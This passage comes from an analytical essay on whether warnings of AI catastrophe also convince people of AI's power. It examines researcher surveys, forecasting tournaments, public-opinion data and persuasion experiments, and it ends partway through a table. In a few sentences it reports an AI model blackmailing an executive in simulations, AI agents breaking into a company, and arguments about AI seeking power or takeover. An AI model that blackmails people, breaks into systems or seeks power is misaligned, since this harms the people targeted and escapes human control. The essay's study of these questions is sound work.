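AI Impacts has surveyed far more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports its surveys of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, with response rates of 17% and 15%. All had recently published at leading AI conferences or, in 2023, in one leading journal. To avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong opinions, AI Impacts paid each participant $50 in 2023 and described the topic only vaguely in the invitations. Only about 8% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. Respondents were much less likely than the summit's guests to have made a career out of the subject.

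The researchers had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These ranged from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. In 2023, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Of all the researchers, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of the net pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. AI Impacts wrote that high hopes and dire concerns are "usually found together".

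They are found together in that the same person considers both possible, but that doesn't make them correlated. Suppose half of all researchers gave an extremely good outcome a 40% chance and an extremely bad one 1%, and the other half gave them 5% and 30%. Every researcher would give both extremes some probability, but the more hopeful ones would be less fearful, so the correlation would be −1. The instruction to assume HLMI also removes any disagreement about C, and that disagreement is what could make hope and fear rise together. The 64% is good evidence that most AI researchers are unsure how things will turn out, but not that the most fearful are also the most hopeful.

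A correlation across individuals would be better evidence. Grace and colleagues don't report one between a researcher's HLMI date and their estimate of the risk, but they have published the anonymised answers, so anybody could calculate it. They do compare several groups, and some of the comparisons suggest that expectations of very good and very bad outcomes go together. Women, for example, generally thought both kinds of outcome less likely than men did.

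Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Their median probability for an extremely good outcome was 15%, compared with 10% in North America. Their median was also higher when AI Impacts asked directly about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10% compared with 5% in North America and Europe.

The pattern has a flaw, because on the question that assumed HLMI, the Asian and North American groups both gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5%. People educated in Asia could be more confident that powerful AI will exist but no more worried about what it would do, though C would have to double to turn 5% into 10% without changing q. Expecting HLMI 11 years sooner can't double anyone's estimate of the chance that it arrives eventually. The countries also differ in many other ways, such as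 how their newspapers write about AI. And people usually answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

Another comparison in the paper seems to show that researchers who had thought more about AI were much more fearful and much less hopeful about it. According to one appendix table, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little. For extremely good outcomes, the figures were 41% and 68%.

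Those figures can't all be right. In the next table in the appendix, people who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a median chance of 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered more than 10%. Their median for extremely good outcomes was also higher than the others', 15% against 10%. Most likely, somebody swapped the 71% and the 41%. If we swap them back, 38% of the two groups combined gave extremely bad outcomes a substantial chance, the same share as in the whole survey. The figures as printed give a combined share of 58%.

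On the corrected reading, people who had thought a lot about the subject were slightly more likely to give weight to extremely good outcomes (71% against 68%) and to extremely bad ones (41% against 34%). That would mildly support the idea that taking AI seriously raises both hope and fear. But Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about AI a lot because they were already concerned, so even a clear pattern wouldn't show that thinking about it changed their views.

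### When the dates moved and the fear did not

If short timelines cause fear of catastrophe, a large change in timelines should change the level of fear. AI Impacts has now asked similar questions four times. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports the main figures.

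| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The catastrophe figures up to 2023 are median probabilities of an extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is developed. The 2024 figure is the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, without that assumption. The median for that question was also 5% in 2023.

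Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome didn't change, and the average fell from 14% to 9%. This counts against the simplest version of the link, in which anyone who shortens their timeline becomes more afraid.

This result counts less against the idea that the two forecasts share a premise. The question was conditional on HLMI and had no deadline, so a change in C shouldn't have affected the answers. If a shorter timeline raises q by leaving less time to prepare, something else must have cancelled the effect. That is possible, since in 2023 governments also began to discuss regulating AI and many scientists signed public warnings about it. The surveys also reached different people. The 2022 survey covered only two conferences, though researchers from those conferences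 gave much the same answers in 2023 as the rest.

The researchers' opinions about what happens after HLMI hardly changed either. In both years, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The median researcher also gave an even chance in both years that automated research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. So the researchers expected HLMI sooner, but they didn't expect a more sudden change after it. Someone who expects people to have decades to adapt after HLMI has little reason to panic if its predicted arrival moves from 2060 to 2047.

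They also doubted that AI would seek power. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait the median researcher gave less than an even chance. Carlsmith's argument depends on that trait, so a researcher could expect HLMI soon and still reject the argument for takeover at the same step as Andreessen and LeCun.

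Forecast dates and risk estimates did move together in the next survey. The HLMI date moved five years earlier, to 2042, and the median risk doubled from 5% to 10%. But opinion changed less than the medians did. In 2023, about 47% of researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, averaging over three versions of the question. In 2024, 51% did, according to Portfolio. Because so many people answer either 5% or 10%, a shift of four or five percentage points in that share is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

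The wording of the question can shift answers by about as much. In 2023, AI Impacts gave each researcher one of three versions at random. One version asked only about catastrophe caused by people being unable to control advanced AI, so it should have received lower answers than the version that covered every way AI could cause a catastrophe. Instead, 51% put the narrower risk at 10% or more, compared with 47% for the broader one. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the broader version reduced the share to 41%. That is roughly what you would expect if most people who fear a catastrophe expect it within a century, but a six-point difference deserves little weight when the same survey produced a four-point difference that makes no logical sense. AI Impacts' *FAQ* stresses instead that the median was at least 5% for every version.

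The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, while the expected HLMI date barely changed and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed the same. The probability of an extremely good outcome was still 10% in 2023, after the expected date had moved much earlier. Four surveys are too few to estimate a trend with confidence, but these three measures clearly haven't risen and fallen together.

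Timelines are also hard to measure. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and others when machines would be able to do every job. The dates should be close, since jobs consist of tasks, but in 2023 they were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs. Researchers also put HLMI 17 years away on average when asked for the year that matched a given probability, but 34 years away when asked for the probability by a given year. The correlation between p(doom) and timelines could therefore change with the wording of the timeline question.

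None of these surveys represents the AI industry. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2024 survey replied. AI Impacts thinks it reached too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where it finds respondents. Those researchers may have seen stronger evidence of AI's capabilities, but they also have a financial interest in AI.

Other surveys suggest that researchers can consider a catastrophe possible without thinking about it much. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio mentions, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. Grace and colleagues report that in a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 36% of 327 natural language processing researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out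 nuclear war. "Plausibly" is vague, so two researchers who both put the chance at 2% might answer differently. To connect that answer with belief in AI's power, you would need to know whether the 36% also expected more from AI than the other respondents did.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. It asked experts and superforecasters, people who have been unusually good at predicting world events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report median estimates of 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological threats, and 4.75% among general experts on existential risk.

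The superforecasters' lower median could simply reflect less confidence that powerful AI was coming. If they agreed with the AI experts about the conditional risk, they would need a much lower C, the probability that powerful AI will exist by 2100. Even if the experts put C at 100%, the superforecasters would have to put it at about 13% to get from the experts' median of 3% to their own of 0.38%. If the experts were less certain, it would have to be lower still. Some people did hold such views in 2022. The groups were also small enough for chance to matter, and the 95% intervals overlap slightly, from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and from 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts.

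The extreme answers are harder to explain this way. The middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. Someone who answered 37% must put q at 37% or more. To reach one in a million with the same q, another person would have to think powerful AI had less than a 1 in 390,000 chance of existing by 2100. Hardly anybody is that sure it won't exist, so people at opposite ends must disagree enormously about what happens once it does.

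The institute also asked members of the public with college degrees the same question, and their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how it was asked. People who first saw examples of very unlikely events gave much lower numbers. So part of the gap between one in a million and 1% may reflect unfamiliarity with small numbers rather than a considered view about AI.

In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people from opposite sides of the dispute. The sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the concerned experts put it at 20%. They spent weeks discussing their differences and looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change somebody's mind, but neither side's estimate moved much. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the roughly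 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

The sceptics and the concerned disagreed far less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years by causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Many of the sceptics therefore took AI's long-run power seriously. Some of the dispute must be about how soon such harm could come, but not all of it, because the thousand-year question also covered harms that people could survive. A sceptic might think AI could make life miserable in the year 2500 but is very unlikely ever to kill everyone.

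Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and other experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. It surveys them monthly about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes their predictions for when an AI model will complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median prediction was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among members of the public.

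So the superforecasters expected this milestone sooner than the experts did. If they are still less worried than the experts, as they were in 2022, the reason can't be that they expect slower near-term progress in AI. But the 2022 and 2026 groups may contain different people, and taking over the world would require far more than writing software for eight hours. A superforecaster could expect rapid progress in software and still give AGI by 2100 a fairly low chance.

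The panel's forecasts of overall progress are easy to misread. After criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of one of them. *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say in 2030 that the world most resembles a scenario of rapid AI progress. This is not a 23% chance of rapid progress, because someone who is sure that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of their colleagues to exaggerate it would give much the same answer. A researcher who used the figure to measure C would be mixing people's beliefs about AI with their beliefs about one another.

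In late spring 2026, the institute also asked the panel for the probability that AI causes a disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. That threshold is much lower than extinction, and misuse alone could reach it. But the same people have now answered questions about capability and about disaster, and the institute didn't choose them for being worried. If the institute published the correlation between those answers, that would be better evidence than the summit's 59 replies.

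Public opinion doesn't fit a simple link between expecting powerful AI and fearing it, because the public expects less progress than experts do and also expects less good to come of it. Portfolio reports that members of the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. For example, they thought generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while the experts said 18%. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. Many people may be thinking of lost jobs and fake videos, which don't require anything close to AGI.

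## Whether warning of the danger convinces people of the power

A survey can show that people who are frightened of AI also expect it to be powerful, but it can't show what everyone else would come to believe if someone frightened them. The persuasive claim is that a warning about catastrophe would also make them more convinced of AI's power. Whether it does should depend on which part of the warning they accept.

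### One listener

Suppose Clara thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody will build transformative AI (C) and a 10% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe (q). She therefore gives catastrophe a 3% chance and transformative AI without catastrophe a 27% chance. Then she goes to a talk about the dangers of AI.

| What the talk changes | C | q | Catastrophe | Power without catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
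| Nothing | 30% | 10% | 3% | 27% |
| Her view of capability | 60% | 10% | 6% | 54% |
| Her view of control | 30% | 40% | 12% | 18% |
| Both | 60% | 40% | 24% | 36% |

If the speaker spends most of the hour on how quickly AI is improving, Clara may double C, her probability that AI becomes powerful, and leave q, her probability of catastrophe if it does, unchanged. Her probability of catastrophe then rises by three percentage points, and her probability of power without catastrophe rises by 27. The speaker meant to frighten her, but the second increase is nine times the first. This ratio is (1 − q)/q, so it would be nine for any listener whose q is 10% and one for a listener whose q is 50%.

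If the speaker instead takes powerful AI for granted and argues that nobody knows how to control it, Clara may raise her q to 40%. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe then quadruples, and her estimate of the chance of powerful AI that is safe falls by a third. Her C stays at 30%, so the talk has not made her more convinced that AI will be powerful.

A speaker who persuades her of both points raises both forecasts. But she started by giving safe power a 27% chance, and once her q is 40%, her C has to rise above 45% for that chance to increase (45% × 60% = 27%).

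The listener's estimate for catastrophe can't exceed C, her estimate for capability, so a very successful warning has to change her view of capability. A speaker who gets her estimate for catastrophe to 50% must also have raised her C to at least 50%. Real listeners, however, may not notice when their estimates conflict.

Clara could also raise her C without hearing any argument for it. If she learns only that famous computer scientists fear extinction, she may conclude that they have seen something impressive. This is the strongest version of the claim that warnings convince people of AI's power, because the fear itself is her evidence.

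### The premise that sticks

Suppose the talk raises Clara's C to 60% and her q to 40%. A week later she reads Belrose and Pope's argument that AI is easy to control, finds it convincing and lowers her q back to 10%. She now gives catastrophe a probability of 6% and safe power 54%. Most of her fear has gone, but she is still twice as confident that powerful AI is coming as she was before the talk.

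This requires Clara's belief in AI's capability to outlast her belief in the danger, which is plausible because she can check capability herself by giving an AI system a hard problem and reading the answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) mentions AI systems good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters expected it. The premises about control rest more on theory. Clara can't watch a superintelligent system discover that power would help it reach its goals, so a clever counterargument may be enough to change her mind about them.

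Products may also have convinced more people of AI's power than warnings have. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the complaint that talk of extinction increased hype and investment. It offers a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT attracted the interest and money, and the resulting rush to develop AI made people worry about existential risk.

Before 2025, AI's capabilities were already visible, but its dangers were more theoretical than they are now. In June of that year, Anthropic published simulations in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair to his wife and his superiors. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Those situations were artificial, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face. People who argue that developers can lose control of AI can now describe cases as well as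 theories.

These cases also demonstrate skill, since an incompetent agent couldn't have broken into Hugging Face. Clara might therefore raise both C and q when she hears about the break-in, and anyone who later argued that AI can be controlled would have to explain away an actual event. Or she might agree with LeCun that OpenAI's sandboxes were badly designed, and so could be impressed by the hacking but think the danger easy to fix. No incident so far can show her that people would permanently fail to stop an AI system. That premise still depends on argument, and by the time anyone could demonstrate it, it would be too late to warn her.

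### When fear lowers hope

An opposing effect is that people tend to judge risky things less beneficial, although a dangerous technology could easily be useful. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* gives examples from an early study, in which people rated motorcycles and nuclear power very high in risk and very low in benefit, and antibiotics and vaccinations the other way round.

Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that this inverse relation was linked to how strongly people liked or disliked what they were judging. In 2000, Finucane and colleagues named the mechanism the affect heuristic. People judge both risk and benefit by their general feeling about a technology, so telling them that the risk is high also lowers the benefit they see. The effect seems to work in the other direction too. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* describes preliminary data from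 Alhakami and Slovic in which information about a technology's benefits made people think it less risky.

If AI is like this, Clara may leave the talk with a bad feeling about it that makes her doubt the promised cures, even though the speaker never mentioned medicine. The example of genetically modified food suggests that fear of a technology may not lead people to admire it. According to the same review, an analysis of a European survey put 60% of respondents in a group who saw risks in such food and no benefits.

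The heuristic may be weak, though. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic* reports that Finucane and colleagues found an average correlation of only −0.12, with a range from 0.07 to −0.44. A correlation of −0.12 accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's answers. In the paper's own data on illegal file sharing, the correlations were −0.15 for music and −0.20 for electronic books. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) found that the inverse relation is at least stable, since it appeared in several areas of life and whether people judged risks and benefits together or separately. Its strength depended on cognitive reflection, the ability to question an intuitive first answer.

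Even a strong affect heuristic wouldn't refute the persuasive claim, because a technology can be powerful without being beneficial. People who rate nuclear energy as dangerous and nearly useless don't think reactors are weak. Clara could likewise decide that AI will be overwhelmingly powerful and do her no good, which would raise her C even as she became less hopeful.

Clara's hope can also fall without any change in her feelings. When her q rose from 10% to 40%, her belief in safe power fell from 27% to 18% by arithmetic alone. To tell whether arithmetic or feeling caused a fall, a researcher could ask her how much good powerful AI would do if it caused no catastrophe. A higher q gives her no reason to lower that answer, but a bad feeling about AI might still lead her to.

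### Risk and benefit in public opinion

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) measured something close to all three quantities in the same people in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited a sample of 1,100 Germans that matched the country's population on age, gender, education and other traits. Each participant rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do in the next ten years. The statements ranged from "AI improves our health" to "AI decides about our death". For each one, participants said whether they expected it to happen, how risky it would be for them and how useful it would be.

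The participants expected most of the developments but didn't look forward to them. They thought self-driving cars and misuse by criminals were the most likely. On average, they rated the developments well above neutral for risk and slightly below neutral for benefit.

Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings and compared these averages across people. Those who saw more risk saw much less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. Those who expected more of the developments to happen saw slightly more risk (0.21) and slightly more benefit (0.14). The signs of these correlations match those in the earlier invented population with sharp disagreement about risk, where belief in capability went with both fear and hope, but more fear went with less hope.

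The match is only rough, because expecting AI to drive cars or help criminals is a much weaker belief than the capability premise, and nobody asked the German participants about extinction. Some of the −0.64 may also come from the study's design. A participant who drew statements about surveillance and warfare would report more risk and less benefit than one who drew statements about medicine, even if they had identical opinions.

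In the same data, people who said they understood AI and felt able to use it expected slightly more of the developments (a correlation of 0.09), saw more benefit (0.27) and saw less risk (−0.18). They may have learned that their fears were exaggerated, or people who were never afraid may have used AI more.

Brauner and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Kelley and colleagues of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. Respondents in all eight broadly agreed that AI would have a significant effect on society, but their fear of it differed by country. Those in the United States, Canada and Australia were mostly worried, while those in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more excited.

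Pew found in 2025 that experts were hopeful about AI and the public doubtful, which is consistent with the German result on familiarity. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that Pew surveyed more than 5,000 members of the public and more than 1,000 people who had published on AI, all in the United States. The experts were more optimistic particularly about medical care, the economy and education. But people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to make a career of it, so the gap can't show that learning about AI's power makes anyone hopeful. Only an experiment can separate the effect of a message from the traits of the people who seek it out.

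### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, to test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about problems such as bias and misinformation. The three online experiments took place between February and June 2024 and had 10,800 participants in all, most of them American and 1,500 British.

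Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing consistent across topics.

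The warnings slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the February experiment and 0.25 in the June one. That is about the same as a quarter of readers moving up one point and the rest not moving. Hoes and Gilardi also used a 10-point scale in June. Ratings on it rose by 0.31 points, but the rise was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The warnings did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms.

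The question was too broad for this to be direct evidence that warnings raise perceived capability. It asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone who became more pessimistic about control would give a higher answer, and so would someone who became more impressed by AI. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that the question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they later asked about each separately.

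One result hints that the headlines about extinction made AI seem more powerful in general. In February, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, which they didn't mention, by 0.18 points. In June the rise was only 0.12 points and wasn't significant after the correction. The rise could also have come from a bad feeling about AI that raised ratings of every kind of harm.

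Ratings of AI's benefits could distinguish between those explanations. Readers should think AI more capable of doing good if the warnings make it seem more powerful, and less capable if the warnings mainly create a bad feeling. Hoes and Gilardi asked about benefits in the same experiments, and in May they also asked about the "perceived power of AI". Their article plots each group's June benefit ratings, but it estimates effects only on ratings of risk and gives no result for perceived power. They have published the data, so another researcher could estimate the effects on benefit ratings and perceived power, and check whether the headlines about benefits made people more afraid.

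### Longer readings

Reading five headlines is much less exposure than hearing a talk or reading a book. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans without a background in computer science seven or eight pages of warnings, taken from an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of the blackmail simulations. They then compared the before and after answers of the 97 people who passed a reading test.

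The study used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Readers became more negative about whether AI is good or bad for society, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. Readers also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 37. That result is less secure because the questions about testing were different before and after, and the later ones may have been harder to answer optimistically.

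Hou and colleagues did ask readers two modest questions about capability: whether AI would be at least as good as human doctors at managing medical treatment in 10 to 20 years, and whether it would match human teachers. Both results were inconclusive. On a combined measure, the evidence favoured no change by a factor of seven, but that measure also covered whether people would want an AI doctor or teacher and whether AI would replace human experts and human company. If readers came to think AI more capable but wanted it less, the two shifts would partly cancel out.

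The readers therefore became gloomier about AI without clearly becoming more impressed by it. This is mild evidence against the persuasive claim, and it is consistent with the warning having mostly changed q. But matching a doctor is far short of transforming the world, and with 97 readers a small change could have gone unnoticed. Hou and colleagues also compared these readers' answers only with the ones they gave earlier, so some readers may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers wanted.

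The main part of the experiment tested whether writing might also exaggerate AI's power by describing it as a person. Critics often object to such language, as in the claim that nobody understands how models "think". Another 718 participants read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, with or without such language. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. If warnings do make AI seem powerful, their claims are a more likely cause than their use of humanlike language.

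The most persuasive warnings may be about harms that don't require powerful AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by authors at advocacy and campaign groups, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about near-term harms raised concern more than those about extinction. A campaigner who acted on this finding would talk about scams and lost jobs, and listeners could believe those warnings while thinking transformative AI very unlikely.

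### Experts and an audience at Harvard

People who already know a lot about AI seem harder to move. Field asked experts about their beliefs, then gave each of them one of four readings at random. Three were warnings: the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarised the case for worrying about AI's goals, Bill Joy warned about several new technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner told a vivid story about the near future. The fourth, a baseline, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

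Field then repeated the nine statements about AI, including the two about capability, which covered how far away AGI is and whether existing methods can produce it. None of the readings had a statistically significant effect, though concern about catastrophe rose a little.

Only 87 people got this far, about 22 for each reading. Answers to the statement about existing methods had a standard deviation of 1.18 points, so the average ratings of two groups that size could easily differ by 0.7 points by chance. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce that margin, but probably not enough to detect a change as small as the 0.28 points in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment. Field's result therefore rules out little more than a dramatic change in people's views.

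The written comments suggest that capability isn't always the easier premise to accept, since some readers reject the argument before they reach the question of control. Several participants objected to how the text they read extrapolated from past trends. One replied that if trends could predict the future, "I would be a very rich man investing in the stock market".

The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed in March 2026 was far more receptive. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

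The 89 participants chose from ranges to give the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer moved from the range centred on 50% to the one centred on 70%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 people kept the same answer, while 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their answer and nobody lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered it.

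The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median estimate before the talk was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. People who have just heard a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker here was one of the study's two authors.

Kestin and Soares didn't ask about capability or benefits, so their results can't show which premise attendees changed their minds about. An attendee who went from 50% to 70% may have been certain all along that powerful AI was coming (C) and raised only the chance that it would lead to catastrophe (q). Another may have kept q at 70% and raised C from about 71% to 100%. Kestin and Soares also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which should have made powerful AI seem more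 likely in both sets of answers.

The reported results of these experiments don't show whether a warning about catastrophe raises the probability people assign to transformative AI. The central causal claim is therefore untested, although Hoes and Gilardi's data could partly answer the question.

### An analogy with side effects

A patient who reads that a painkiller may cause severe drowsiness might conclude that it must be strong, but might equally conclude that it is badly made. If people reason in the first way about AI, a warning about its dangers could work as a recommendation.

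An experiment on chatbots supports the second reaction, at least for one kind of warning. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used a chatbot with no label or one of three warnings above the conversation. The mildest only disclosed that the chatbot was AI, and made no significant difference to people's views of the system. The other two warned of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Both slightly reduced trust in the chatbot's performance, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and made people less likely to say they would use it again. The most severe warning, which also described the effects of sycophancy, lowered the perceived quality of the answers too. However, the labels did little to make people less open to the chatbot's advice.

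Flattery, however, is a defect in a chatbot, whereas drowsiness might be a sign that a painkiller is working. An AI takeover is more like the drowsiness, because it could happen only if the system was very capable. The distinction could also matter for real warnings about AI. A story about a chatbot that invents facts may make AI seem unreliable, while one about agents that break into a company may make it seem powerful.

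### The experiment that would test the claim

A better test would give different people different parts of the argument. Researchers could randomly assign participants to one of four readings of the same length, then ask them all the same questions.

| Reading | What it argues | If it raises C |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated article | Nothing about AI | This group provides the comparison |
| Capability only | AI will soon do nearly all intellectual work | The argument for capability is persuasive |
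| Control only | If such AI existed, people might lose control of it | People infer power from danger |
| Full warning | Both | The persuasive claim is true, at least at first |

The researchers would ask how likely it is that AI able to do nearly all intellectual work will exist by 2050. They would then ask how likely a catastrophe would be if it did exist, and how much good it would do if there were no catastrophe. These questions would measure C, q and any bad feeling about AI separately. A few questions about other technologies, such as gene therapy, would help disguise the study's purpose and show whether frightened people give higher numbers to everything.

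To find out which premise lasts, the researchers could give half of those who read the full warning a second article, arguing that AI is easy to control, and question everyone again a month later. If q returns to its earlier level but C stays up, warnings leave people believing more in safe power than they did before, as in Clara's case. If both return to their earlier levels, the warning had no lasting effect on either.

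The experiment would need roughly 2,800 people, about a quarter of the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited. This estimate assumes that people's answers for C have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. Each group would then need about 565 people, with twice as many in the full-warning group so that the researchers can divide it later. They would have to start with more than 2,800 to allow for people who don't come back after a month.

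## The charge that warnings are advertising

Some critics think that warnings about AI convince people of its power, and that AI companies profit from this. In their view, a chief executive who says AI could destroy humanity is also telling investors that he owns something extraordinarily powerful, and journalists who repeat the warning spread the advertisement for free.

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave this its usual name, "criti-hype", in a 2021 essay. Criti-hype is criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a technology's power but calls that power terrible instead of marvellous. Vinsel described it as "taking press releases from startups and covering them with hellscapes", a line the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow quotes in Pluralistic's *The real AI fight*, from November 2023. The idea applies to other technologies too.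 Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast page about Vinsel's essay, also mentions social media and biogenetics.

### From criti-hype to *The AI Con*

Doctorow's older example is online advertising. Technology companies boasted that they could hack people's brains to make them buy things, and critics repeated the boast as an accusation. A Facebook salesman could then ask for a 40% premium, because even the company's critics agreed that its advertisements could control people's minds.

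Doctorow applied the idea to AI on his blog, Pluralistic, after Hollywood's writers ended a 148-day strike in 2023. He reasoned that if writers feared AI would soon take their jobs, investors had a reason to fund it and employers had a reason to buy it. He also extended Vinsel's complaint about critics to the industry's own talk of safety. He paraphrased the sales pitch as "Our technology is so powerful that it endangers the human race", followed by an appeal to invest in it and use it to replace workers. He contrasted this with work on AI ethics, which deals with how badly AI does what its sellers promise.

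In *The real AI fight*, Doctorow argues that doomers and accelerationists are "effectively standing on the same spot", because both expect language models to become superintelligences. He credits the technology writer Molly White, whom Werd I/O's *Effective obfuscation* quotes as saying that this assumption distracts people from biased algorithms and the erosion of artists' rights. White and Doctorow accept that both forecasts rest on the same premise, but reject the forecasts because they reject that premise.

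The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the same case at book length in *The AI Con* (2025). They begin with a Senate forum in late 2023 where Senator Chuck Schumer asked everybody for their p(doom) and "p(hope)". The answers for doom ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such estimates "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". They suspect that p(doom) appeals to powerful people because it lets them imagine themselves as humanity's rescuers. In *Beyond the Hype*, their summary of the book, they write that fear of doom depends on the concept of AGI, which they consider poorly defined.

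Bender and Hanna also argue that hype hurts people whether or not it is true. *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* describes a Tesla employee who died when his car ran off the road in its "Full Self-Driving" mode, and a lawyer who cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. These are good examples of harm from exaggeration. But both involved promises that a system would be useful rather than warnings that it was dangerously powerful, so they don't show that warnings about extinction do the same damage.

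In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), Doctorow fears that a salesman will persuade your boss to replace you with an AI that can't do your job. If so, the danger is false belief in AI's power, and a warning that strengthens that belief makes things worse, even if it is sincere.

### Effect, motive and falsity

"Warnings are advertising" can mean that warnings promote AI, that companies issue them to promote it, or that the capabilities they describe don't exist, and each of these charges needs its own evidence.

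| Charge | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
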